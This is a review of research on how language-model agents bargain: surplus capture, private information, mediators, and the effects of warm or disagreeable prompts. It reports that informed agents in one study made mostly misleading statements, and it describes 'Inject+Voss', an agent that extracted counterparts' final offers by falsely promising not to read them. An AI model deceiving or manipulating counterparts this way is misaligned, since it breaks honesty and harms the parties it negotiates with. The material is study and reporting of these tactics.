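In one experiment, GPT-5's overall share rose from 52% to 97% when it was told the counterpart's rules, urgency, stance and reservation price. Its share reached only 62% when it was told everything except the reservation price, so most of its shortfall came from having to guess the other side's limit. If GPT-5 had simply preferred to agree, it would have kept settling for middling prices after learning that limit. GPT-4o-mini did no better with the full information, taking 18% compared with 21% without it, so its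 difficulty was in acting on what it knew.

In the other experiment, the researchers removed the counterpart's messages and left only its prices and decisions. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 67.8% to 71.8%, and Grok 4.20's from 59.6% to 63.5%. The messages had no effect on the counterpart's prices, so these models seem to have been giving up about four points of surplus in response to the messages themselves. This looks like shallow concession, but it accounts for only a small part of the surplus they left unclaimed.

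### Cautious offers can produce an ordinary total

An agent can also concede too much by making an overly generous offer, even if it makes no further concessions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the offers of people, language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same trading game.

Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colours. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two each accept or refuse. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random. After nine proposals, each player's payoff is the increase in the value of their chips.

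The 216 human participants played 144 games for real money. Qian and colleagues then ran the same starting positions with groups made up entirely of copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, removes those that don't fit the players' decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

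A worked example shows why an offer that everyone accepts may be a poor one. Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.20 and offers five of them for some number of green chips. If the others accept any trade that benefits them, the player's prospects are:

| Green chips requested | Gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.50 | 95% | $0.48 |
| 5 | $1.50 | 80% | $1.20 |
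| 7 | $2.50 | 56% | $1.39 |
| 9 | $3.50 | 21% | $0.73 |

The proposer's best request is seven green chips, although the others will refuse it almost half the time. Green chips act as money, so the number requested affects only how the two sides divide the surplus from a completed trade. The total surplus therefore doesn't measure how hard the proposer bargained.

In the three-colour game, language models obtained up to 62% of the largest possible surplus and people obtained 59%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro obtained less. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a good deal for the other players, who usually accepted. People proposed more even splits of the gains, and their partners refused more of them. The Bayesian agents asked for much more and were often refused, but they obtained 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game.

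GPT-4o's offers support the criticism of excessive caution, and the Bayesian result shows that tough offers don't necessarily reduce the total. But the Bayesian agents may have done better because of careful inference rather than toughness. Both language models also date from 2024, and the two newer ones the researchers tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades.

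### Insisting depends on the counterpart

Each group in Qian and colleagues' study contained only one kind of player, so a cautious model never negotiated with a tough one. Whether caution is a mistake depends on how often cautious models face tough ones.

Imagine that two principals are dividing a surplus of 10 points and each sends an agent that either insists on 7 or settles for what it can get. Two settlers get 5 each. An insister gets 7 from a settler, who keeps 3. Two insisters reach no deal and get nothing, the same as an agent that always walks away. If a share x of the possible counterparts insist, the average payoffs are:

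Insisting: 7(1 − x)

Settling: 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x

Insisting and settling have equal payoffs when x, the share of insisters, is 40%. Insisting has the higher payoff below that share, and settling has the higher payoff above it. Agreeing at once would therefore be a mistake in a market full of settlers but sensible in one full of insisters.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study language models that divide a set of items, where each model's values for the items are private. They treat each model as a strategy that a principal could choose, estimate how the models fare against one another, and look for equilibria, in which no principal would gain by switching models. Comparing different models is a better basis for judging concessions than testing a model against copies of itself, because a model that concedes too readily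 can look adequate when its counterpart does the same.

### Bargaining power described in words

A negotiator with good alternatives and plenty of time can hold out for a better offer. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models adjust to such advantages in the sale of a house. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the results with earlier negotiations between people.

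People typically settled at $230,000, which splits the surplus evenly. The median price for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which gives the entire surplus to the buyer. On price alone, these medians are the strongest case of over-conceding in these studies, although the buyers who gained were copies of the same models. The GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini sellers often revealed their minimum early in the conversation.

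Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to give one or both sides a strong or weak position. A strong seller had keen interest from buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. A stronger seller should raise the price and a stronger buyer should lower it. The median prices below are in thousands of dollars and come from prompts that included details of the house and nearby sales.

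| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's price moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. o4-mini got $8,700 more as a weak seller than as a strong one.

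The prompts explain some of this behavior. They gave buyers a "target price" of $225,000, so buyers that opened at that price were following instructions. A better alternative normally raises the least a seller should accept, but here the prompts only described the advantage and left both reservation prices unchanged. An agent that looked only at its numbers had no reason to ask for more, so these results are poor evidence that models ignore their payoffs. A clearer test would change the numbers, for example by giving the seller a firm offer of $232,000 from another buyer and seeing whether it refuses anything lower.

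The results also cast doubt on whether each model has a fixed degree of firmness. GPT-4.1-mini's sellers took none of the surplus in the original negotiations, but 50% or more in every scenario with the new prompts and details of the house. Zhang and colleagues found that models' styles stayed stable when the counterpart changed, but they kept the instructions nearly the same. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, which is hard to establish from four small models. In TERMS-Bench, the best model's overall share was 3.7 times that of GPT-4o-mini, one of those four.

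## What agents know about each other's payoffs

In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5 took nearly all of the surplus when it knew everything about its scripted counterpart, and the counterpart lost as much as GPT-5 gained. It is harder to predict whether two agents do better jointly when they know each other's payoffs, because each can use that information both to find a good trade and to work out how much it can demand.

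### Why rational bargainers miss good deals

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value for an item could each be any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A seller with a cost of 40 can make one final offer. If it asks for a price p, the chance that the buyer's value is high enough is (100 − p)/100, so the seller's average gain is:

(p − 40) × (100 − p)/100

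The seller's average gain is largest at a price of 70, where the seller gains 30 points three times in ten. If the buyer's value is 60, the buyer refuses, and the two miss a deal worth 20 points of joint surplus. Asking 70 was still the right choice, because a price of 50, which this buyer would have accepted, earns less on average across all the buyers the seller might have faced.

Letting both sides influence the price does not solve the problem. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983, the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the buyer bids 8.3 plus two-thirds of its value. With a cost of 40 and a value of 60, the seller asks for 51.7, the buyer bids 48.3 and they don't trade. They trade only when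 the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Only 56% of the pairs that could gain from trading do so, but these pairs have the most to gain and account for 84% of the available surplus.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining rules can do better in this example, and that some loss is unavoidable in a much wider class of cases. Their theorem assumes that:

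- one seller and one buyer can trade a single item for money, and both care only about their average gain;
- the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap;
- each side knows its own value but only the probabilities of the other's.

Under these conditions, if both sides play strategically, no bargaining procedure, including free conversation, can produce a trade every time the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. The exceptions are procedures in which a party takes part expecting to lose or an outsider pays a subsidy.

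The reason is that getting both sides to report their values honestly requires a subsidy. Suppose a coordinator asks for those values and orders a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The buyer has no reason to understate its value if its report cannot affect the price, so the coordinator charges it the seller's cost. For the same reason, the coordinator pays the seller the buyer's value. With a cost of 40 and a value of 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and the coordinator has to cover the difference of 20. In the example above, the average shortfall is as large as the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would work.

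If the seller's highest possible cost is below the buyer's lowest possible value, a fixed price between the two always works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. For example, if the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe a different solution, in which each side owns half of the item. Neither side then knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so its temptations to overstate and understate its value cancel out.

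People can also exceed the limit by being more open than strategic play would allow. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that people who could talk before naming their prices exceeded the equilibrium level of efficiency, especially when they talked face to face. The two sides often agreed on a single price that reflected both their values.

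How much surplus must be lost depends on the probabilities. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best possible rules always secure at least half of the maximum gains, and barely more than half in the worst cases.

An efficiency of 84% could therefore be the best possible result in one game and a poor one in another. But the theorem doesn't justify accepting a deal below one's fallback value, and because it covers only a single item, it can't be used to determine how much of the unclaimed surplus in AgenticPay was unattainable. It does suggest a test. If secrecy keeps agents from reaching the maximum, showing them each other's payoffs should close the gap.

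### When the less informed side gets more

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that bargainers who knew the other side's limit could not push the price close to it, although that knowledge should have let them. Pairs of identical models negotiated over groceries such as rice and soap in the simultaneous-price game, with messages and up to six rounds. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only the range from which its counterpart's reservation price came.

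All five models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. The theorem does not apply here, because the seller's range always lay below the buyer's. The buyer took 58% to 70% of the surplus, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both prices, and the seller took 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them.

The uninformed agents opened aggressively because they did not know what the counterpart could accept. In about two-thirds of negotiations, the counterpart could not profitably accept their first price. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more than they did when both sides were fully informed. However, a language model acting as judge rated the informed agents' statements as mostly misleading, with average honesty scores of 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4. Training the agents for profit lowered honesty further. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations,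 the uninformed buyer lost about half of its price advantage but the uninformed seller kept most of its own, so much of the advantage came from the price offers themselves.

This resembles Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, where knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the seller. But all the negotiations were between copies of the same model, so they can't show whether a tougher informed agent would have done better.

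In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models negotiated prices with one another in 15,000 negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit. The most successful model opened far above its cost, then conceded enough to reach a deal. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest agreement rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and the lowest agreement rate as a buyer.

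### Rankings or exact payoffs

Erdogan and colleagues tested directly whether more information helps a pair of agents. They ran ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through three games, usually with copies of the same model on every side. Each game had three levels of disclosure:

| Game | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap resources | Own values only | Also the counterpart's ranking of the resources | Also the counterpart's exact values |
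| A buyer and a seller bargain over a price | Own limit only | Also whether a mutually profitable price exists | Both limits |
| Three buyers and three sellers bid in an auction | Own limit only | Also who ranks where on each side | Everyone's limits |

The agents' only goal was their own gain. The bargaining prompt stated that there was no extra reward for agreement, equality or fairness.

The researchers score the best offer as candidate quality, Q, and the final outcome as realised performance, W. Q counts only offers that would have left neither side worse off than having no deal. In the resource game, both scores are shares of the largest possible total gain. The difference, L = Q − W, measures what the agents found but failed to secure. In the auction, Q instead measures what the buyers and sellers would have gained if every profitable pair formed by their bids had traded.

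An example from the resource game shows that more information can lower the total payoff. Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y. Each prefers the resource the other has more of. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 played this market at each disclosure level. When they knew only their own values, they swapped one unit for one. When they also knew each other's rankings, they swapped two for two, which is the best possible trade. When they knew each other's exact values, A gave one X and received two Y.

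The study's markets include one set of values in which A values X at 30 and Y at 70, while B values X at 80 and Y at 20. With those values, the three trades would work out as follows:

| Information | Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 1 X for 1 Y | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50% |
| Coarse | 2 X for 2 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 | 100% |
| Full | 1 X for 2 Y | 110 | 40 | 150 | 75% |

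In the last trade, A keeps a unit of X that is worth 30 to it and would have been worth 80 to B. If A proposed this trade in reply to B's offer of a two-for-two swap, it would be making an extractive counteroffer, because the change raises A's gain by 30 points but lowers B's by 80 and the total by 50. If the game had money, A could ask for a higher price, which would move surplus from B to A without reducing the total. Without money, A can take a larger share only by changing the quantities, which reduces the total gain. Knowing the exact values makes such a demand easier because A can check that B would still come out ahead and might therefore accept.

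Moving from coarse to full information had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Resource trade, share of maximum | Price bargaining, scaled Nash product | Auction, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% → 79.0% | Rose | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
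| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

In the resource game, GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum total with rankings alone, so exact values could hardly improve its trades. Instead, they gave it better grounds for demanding more. In markets where B had more to gain from an extractive demand, the number of extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain increased by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve, and with exact values it proposed better trades that benefited both sides. GPT-6 Luna made more extractive counteroffers and still reached a higher total, so the number of these offers is not enough to predict the result.

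Exact values helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources, swapping everything each side had in abundance captured only 43% to 72% of the maximum, and the agents had to choose which items to trade. In this setting, nine of the ten models did better with full information than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol did about the same. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% with rankings to 80.4% with full information.

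Conversation can make up for some of the missing information. When two-resource negotiations ran for twelve messages instead of two, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents initially knew only their own values, but 2.8 points if they started with full information. This test used only six markets.

### More agreement, less balance

The price-bargaining results look worse than they are when judged only by the Nash product. In four-message negotiations, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, as one would expect, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on private information. But the average Nash product of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, as the two agents divided the gains much less evenly.

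The order of moves explains much of the imbalance. The agent that sends the last message can only accept or reject, so in a two-message game the first agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they went first and 0.4% when they went second. An agent that knows its counterpart's limit can ask for almost all of the surplus, because the counterpart still gains slightly by accepting.

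More messages made the deals more balanced for several models, but GPT-5.1 often used the deadline to its advantage. In six-message games with full information, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with five when it knew only that a profitable price existed. In 13 of those 17, the agent making the final offer demanded more than it had in its previous one.

These games also help explain why Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed agents did so poorly. When the seller made the only offer, it gained more with all ten models if it alone had exact information than if both sides had coarse information. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller's exact information left its gain unchanged or lower for nine of the models. Knowing the counterpart's limit therefore seems to help mainly when the agent can make an offer that the counterpart cannot answer with a counteroffer.

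Hard bargaining is most costly in the auctions, where everyone submits one price without seeing the others' prices, and a buyer and seller trade only if the bid is at least the asking price. Suppose both know that an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 70, each is trying to take three-quarters of the surplus, and both get nothing. Perfectly rational bidders could also fail to trade, because each side's best price depends on what it expects the other to submit.

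With full information, sellers set asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The bids still ranked the participants well, and the resulting pairs could have produced over 99% of the maximum gains. Claude Opus 5.5 secured only 64.1% of those gains because too many of the pairs failed to trade. The losses were greatest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, which gave both sides more to bargain over.

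The main experiments requested low reasoning effort and did not measure how much a model's behaviour varies across repeats of the same market. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight, but a 30-point drop in the auction is hard to dismiss.

### Mediators and mixed pairs

Another option is to give the exact payoffs to a mediator. In 30 of the resource markets, Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose a trade that would maximise the total gain. The trade went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. With full information, the four models tested as mediators came close to the maximum. When the mediator had less information, the agents did better by talking to each other, because they could learn from offers and replies, which the mediator could not do.

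For the same four models, direct negotiation worked better with rankings than with exact values. This suggests that exact values are most useful to someone who does not profit from them, although the mediated version also had a different goal and procedure. The researchers also gave the mediator the true values, whereas a real mediator would have to ask, and each side might misstate its values to get a better proposal. Yang and Nyarko reduced that risk by bringing in their mediator after the parties had a deal to fall back on. Their participants also said they were more satisfied with the final agreement and thought it fairer.

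Disclosure also affected negotiations between different models. Erdogan and colleagues tested every possible pair of Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, with each model in both roles. In resource trades, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained between 10.8 and 23.8 percentage points, depending on the market, when exact values replaced rankings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in markets where one side had more to gain from extractive demands, and hardly changed in the others. In auctions, full information lowered the total for every pairing by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

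### The cost of holding out

Most experiments compare agents with a maximum that may be unattainable when information is private. The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead calculates what rational bargainers would achieve with the same private information. A buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer.

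Each side's profit shrinks by a fixed proportion every round. A side that keeps 90% of its profit from one round to the next gets 81% of the original value from a third-round deal, while one that keeps 40% gets 16%. The prompts gave both agents these rates and the payoff formula.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves in the main experiment:

| | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Efficiency before delay costs | Efficiency after delay costs |
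|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Private information would make rational bargainers lose 3.6% of the maximum, entirely through delay. The agents lost 33.8%, so private information alone explains only a small part of their loss. They usually found good contracts but took too long to agree on them.

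Some of the delay came from poor opening offers. A rational seller would make a first offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters. The models instead opened, as sellers, with an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between the quantities suited to high and low demand. Some of the delay also came from sellers holding out. When GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as the seller than GPT-5-mini did, and earned an average of $931 compared with GPT-5-mini's $680.

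It is uncertain how much the delay matters in practice. A round between language models takes seconds, and the study treats efficiency after delay costs as a stress test. But the prompt included those costs in the payoff function, so delay did reduce the agents' profit as their instructions defined it.

At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations by the baseline models, the weakest group, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Nearly all of these deals involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason step by step before answering.

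Excessive politeness does not seem to be the main reason agents leave surplus unclaimed, since overly polite agents would settle quickly and make modest demands. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 captured over 97% of the maximum surplus in simple trades, then lost some of it when having exact payoff figures led them to ask for more. In supply-chain negotiations, the flagship models found better contracts than the weaker models but took longer to sign them. Telling agents to bargain harder would probably make these losses worse.

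The models still show signs of favoring compromise. When the supply-chain buyer was far less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers played by the models got 40.2%. When the buyer was the more patient one, its equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models' buyers got 70.9%. The payment can divide the surplus in any proportion, so a more even split did not have to reduce the pair's total surplus.

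The same model can reject profitable deals and accept unprofitable ones. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down 25, saying the price was below cost, although it recorded a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. It then refused a final offer of 26 and got nothing. In another negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it, although it concluded in its private notes in the same reply that it should reject the offer.

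## Politeness, warmth and personality

Language models usually write courteously, so a reader can easily mistake their politeness for a willingness to concede. A seller can thank the buyer in every message and still refuse to lower its price. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure what the agents write separately from what they offer.

### Polite wording and generous offers

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another. Each prompt was scored from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. In one scenario, the agents negotiated the sale of a used chair. The seller could return the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so any price in between benefited both.

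| Selling agent | Warmth | Dominance | Prices asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100, $90, $85 | Sells for $80 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150, $135, $130, $128, $126 | Sells for $126 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150, then $140 | Buyer walks away |

Mr. Nice Guy and Therapist 2.0 were equally warm, but only Mr. Nice Guy was generous. It settled at the exact midpoint, while Therapist 2.0 praised the buyer's taste, added a small cushion, and got $6 more than the store's price. The Art of the Deal mocked its counterpart's offers, but rudeness alone did not lose the sale. A buyer who can pay $120 elsewhere should refuse to pay $140, even if the seller asks kindly.

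Researchers measure wording by counting expressions such as thanks and questions, or by having another language model label each message. They measure generosity from the offers. A seller that drops from $100 to $90 gives up $10 whatever it writes. The cleanest experiment changes either wording or generosity and holds the other fixed. Zhang and colleagues came close when they removed a scripted counterpart's messages but kept its prices. Their experiment measured how an agent responds to another's words, but it didn't test whether an agent that writes politely also concedes more.

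### A competition between prompts

Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Each submitted one prompt that had to work in any role. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The entrants then saw their results and revised their prompts, and 197 agents negotiated the chair sale, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent faced every other agent in each game, for 180,098 negotiations across both rounds. The paper describes one meeting per pair, but this total requires two, presumably with the roles reversed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their prompts.

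GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and the two sets of scores matched well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). These scores describe the instructions, which could affect both the agents' wording and their offers.

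Vaccaro and colleagues then fitted this formula to the results of each game:

payoff = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

Here b is the average difference in payoff between agents that are equally dominant but one point apart in warmth. In the price games, the payoff is the agent's gain over its fallback value. In the contract games, it is measured in points, and each side gets 500 if there is no deal. The table multiplies b by 50 to compare a fairly cold agent with a fairly warm one.

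| Game | Own payoff, all negotiations | Own payoff, completed deals | Total payoff, all negotiations | Total payoff, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | | |
| Used chair | +$3 | No clear difference | | |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +338 points | No clear difference |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | +522 points | No clear difference |

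Warmer agents earned more because they reached more deals, though in three of the four games they earned less from the deals they completed. The researchers conclude that warmth was associated with better results on every main measure, which is correct when failed negotiations are included.

Most of what warmer agents gave up went to their counterparts. In completed rental deals, an agent with 50 more points of warmth earned about 88 points less once the researchers also accounted for the counterpart's personality, and an agent whose counterpart was 50 points warmer earned about 84 points more. Warm prompts therefore seem to have produced more generous offers as well as friendlier messages.

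The benefits of dominance were less consistent. Among completed deals, a dominance score 50 points higher was associated with about $4 more in the chair sale and 28 more payoff points in the employment game, but with no clear difference in the other two negotiations. Entrants who submitted prompts in both rounds nevertheless tended to make their agents more dominant and less warm after seeing their first results.

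None of this proves that adding warmth to a prompt would improve its results. People chose what to write, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice in other ways. One of the coldest prompts, for example, was "Be the worst negotiator possible." Warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in payoffs.

Two of the most successful agents relied on other methods. NegoMate, the overall winner, wrote a long private analysis before negotiating, covering its priorities, its limits and what its counterpart might want. It earned the most points in the contract games, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings. Inject+Voss asked its counterparts to list their next offers and their final one, and falsely promised that it would not see the answers. One buyer listed $120 as its final offer for the chair, and Inject+Voss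 accepted it, taking the whole surplus. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents.

### How warmth can raise the joint surplus

When agents negotiate over several issues, warmth can help them find a trade that benefits both, but only if it leads them to exchange information and use it. An agent can find such a trade by asking what its counterpart cares about most and answering the same question honestly. Conceding the same amount on every issue is generous but does not help the agents find one.

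Warmer agents in the competition asked more questions, about one more every five messages for 50 extra points of warmth. But the total payoff of their completed deals was no higher, so there is no sign that the questions led to better trades.

The total payoff rose because fewer negotiations failed. A completed rental contract was worth roughly 5,500 points to the two sides together, while a failed negotiation left them with 1,000, so about twelve more deals in every hundred would account for the extra 522 points. Among completed deals, the total varied by only about 2% in the employment game and 5% in the rental game. Either the games gave the agents little opportunity to show skill at trading, or nearly all of the agents found similar trades.

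This benefit depends on how often negotiations fail. The competition's agents reached agreement 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the game. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini also missed many possible deals, but the leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible. Warmth could hardly raise those models' agreement rate, so a more generous agent would mostly give surplus away.

### Agreeable and disagreeable agents

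Experimenters can also assign agents a personality. Agreeableness, one of five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, runs from cold and selfish to kind and cooperative. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested this trait in price negotiations over consumer products. The low-agreeableness prompt described both agents as very unkind, very uncooperative and very selfish, among other things, and the high-agreeableness prompt used the opposite adjectives. Each model completed 100 negotiations per condition.

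| Model | No personality | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The figures are agreement rates. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4's rate without a personality as 31% in one place and 40% in another. A fourth model, Grok-3, did not reach agreement under any of the prompts.

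The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o changed its opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to its usual 95%, but accepted an offer in only 1%. Both models changed their offers less often when Keluskar and colleagues instead told them to keep making proposals but never accept. GPT-4o did so in 63% of negotiations, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, compared with 36% when it was disagreeable.

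Low agreeableness therefore mainly affected whether GPT-4o accepted an offer. However, the flexibility measure counts any change of offer, however small, so it cannot show that the agents made substantial concessions. DeepSeek V3.1 also became much less flexible, changing its offer in 47% of negotiations instead of 88%.

Harsh adjectives caused part of the effect. GPT-4o's agreement rate rose from 1% to 16% when the prompt used milder wording, describing the agents as direct, candid, independent-minded and "skeptical of consensus". Even this prompt comes close to discouraging agreement, as "uncooperative" does, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a personality from that of an instruction not to settle. The experiment also reports no payoffs, so we cannot tell whether the agents turned down good deals or deals worse than their fallback, which an agent should reject whatever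 its personality.

The effect on offers is easier to see when only one side has a personality. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) assigned a personality to a buyer demanding a refund, but not to the seller, who wanted a negative review removed. They measured the buyer's concession as 100% minus the refund it requested, so a buyer asking for 60% of its money back had conceded 40%.

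In negotiations over a refund, highly agreeable buyers conceded more than 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers mostly stayed below 10%. The agreeable buyers reached agreement in 20% of negotiations and the disagreeable buyers in none. About 10% of the agreeable buyers' words expressed positive emotion, compared with 5% for the disagreeable buyers. Because concessions and positive wording increased together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of friendlier wording.

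The agreement rates are weak evidence. Han and colleagues do not name the model or give the number of negotiations, but every reported rate is a multiple of 10%, which would fit ten runs per condition. A 20% rate would then mean two deals. Buyers prompted to be reserved also reached 20%, although the paper's text gives around 10%. The concession measure is flawed too, because it covers only the refund. A buyer that accepts less money in return for an apology may have made a good trade, but it is scored only as a loss.

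### The same instructions in Korean and English

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate the sale of 12 items listed on Craigslist, in either English or Korean. Buyers were assigned a cooperative personality, a headstrong one or none, and some sellers urgently needed cash. The researchers recorded the message in each turn separately from the action and, where relevant, the price. They ran 432 negotiations, and 430 produced usable results.

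Agreement was much more common in Korean (77.3%) than in English (52.5%). Cooperative buyers agreed 98.6% of the time in both languages, so the difference came from the other buyers. Buyers with no assigned personality agreed 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean, while headstrong buyers agreed 34.0% of the time in English and 59.7% in Korean.

The buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers then conceded more. The study measures prices by their position between the buyer's target and the seller's. If those targets were $70 and $100, the Korean-speaking sellers' concessions would be about $10 larger on average. The average agreed price would be about $78 in Korean and $85 in English, but the two averages do not cover the same deals because different negotiations succeeded in each language.

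A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled acts that could offend or pressure the other side, such as rejecting an offer, and noted whether the speaker softened them. These acts were about equally common in both languages, but sellers softened 11.7% of them in Korean and 3.6% in English. Sellers were therefore more polite and more generous in Korean, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other. The researchers checked the labels only informally.

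The targets complicate the result because the seller's was above the buyer's, so no price could satisfy both. Many buyers in the English negotiations treated the target as a firm limit and walked away. When the buyer had no assigned personality and the seller was not urgent, only four of 36 English negotiations ended in a deal. Cooperative buyers facing the same sellers reached a deal every time, but the average price was 94% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The prompts gave no fallback values, so we can't tell which of these deals were worth making.

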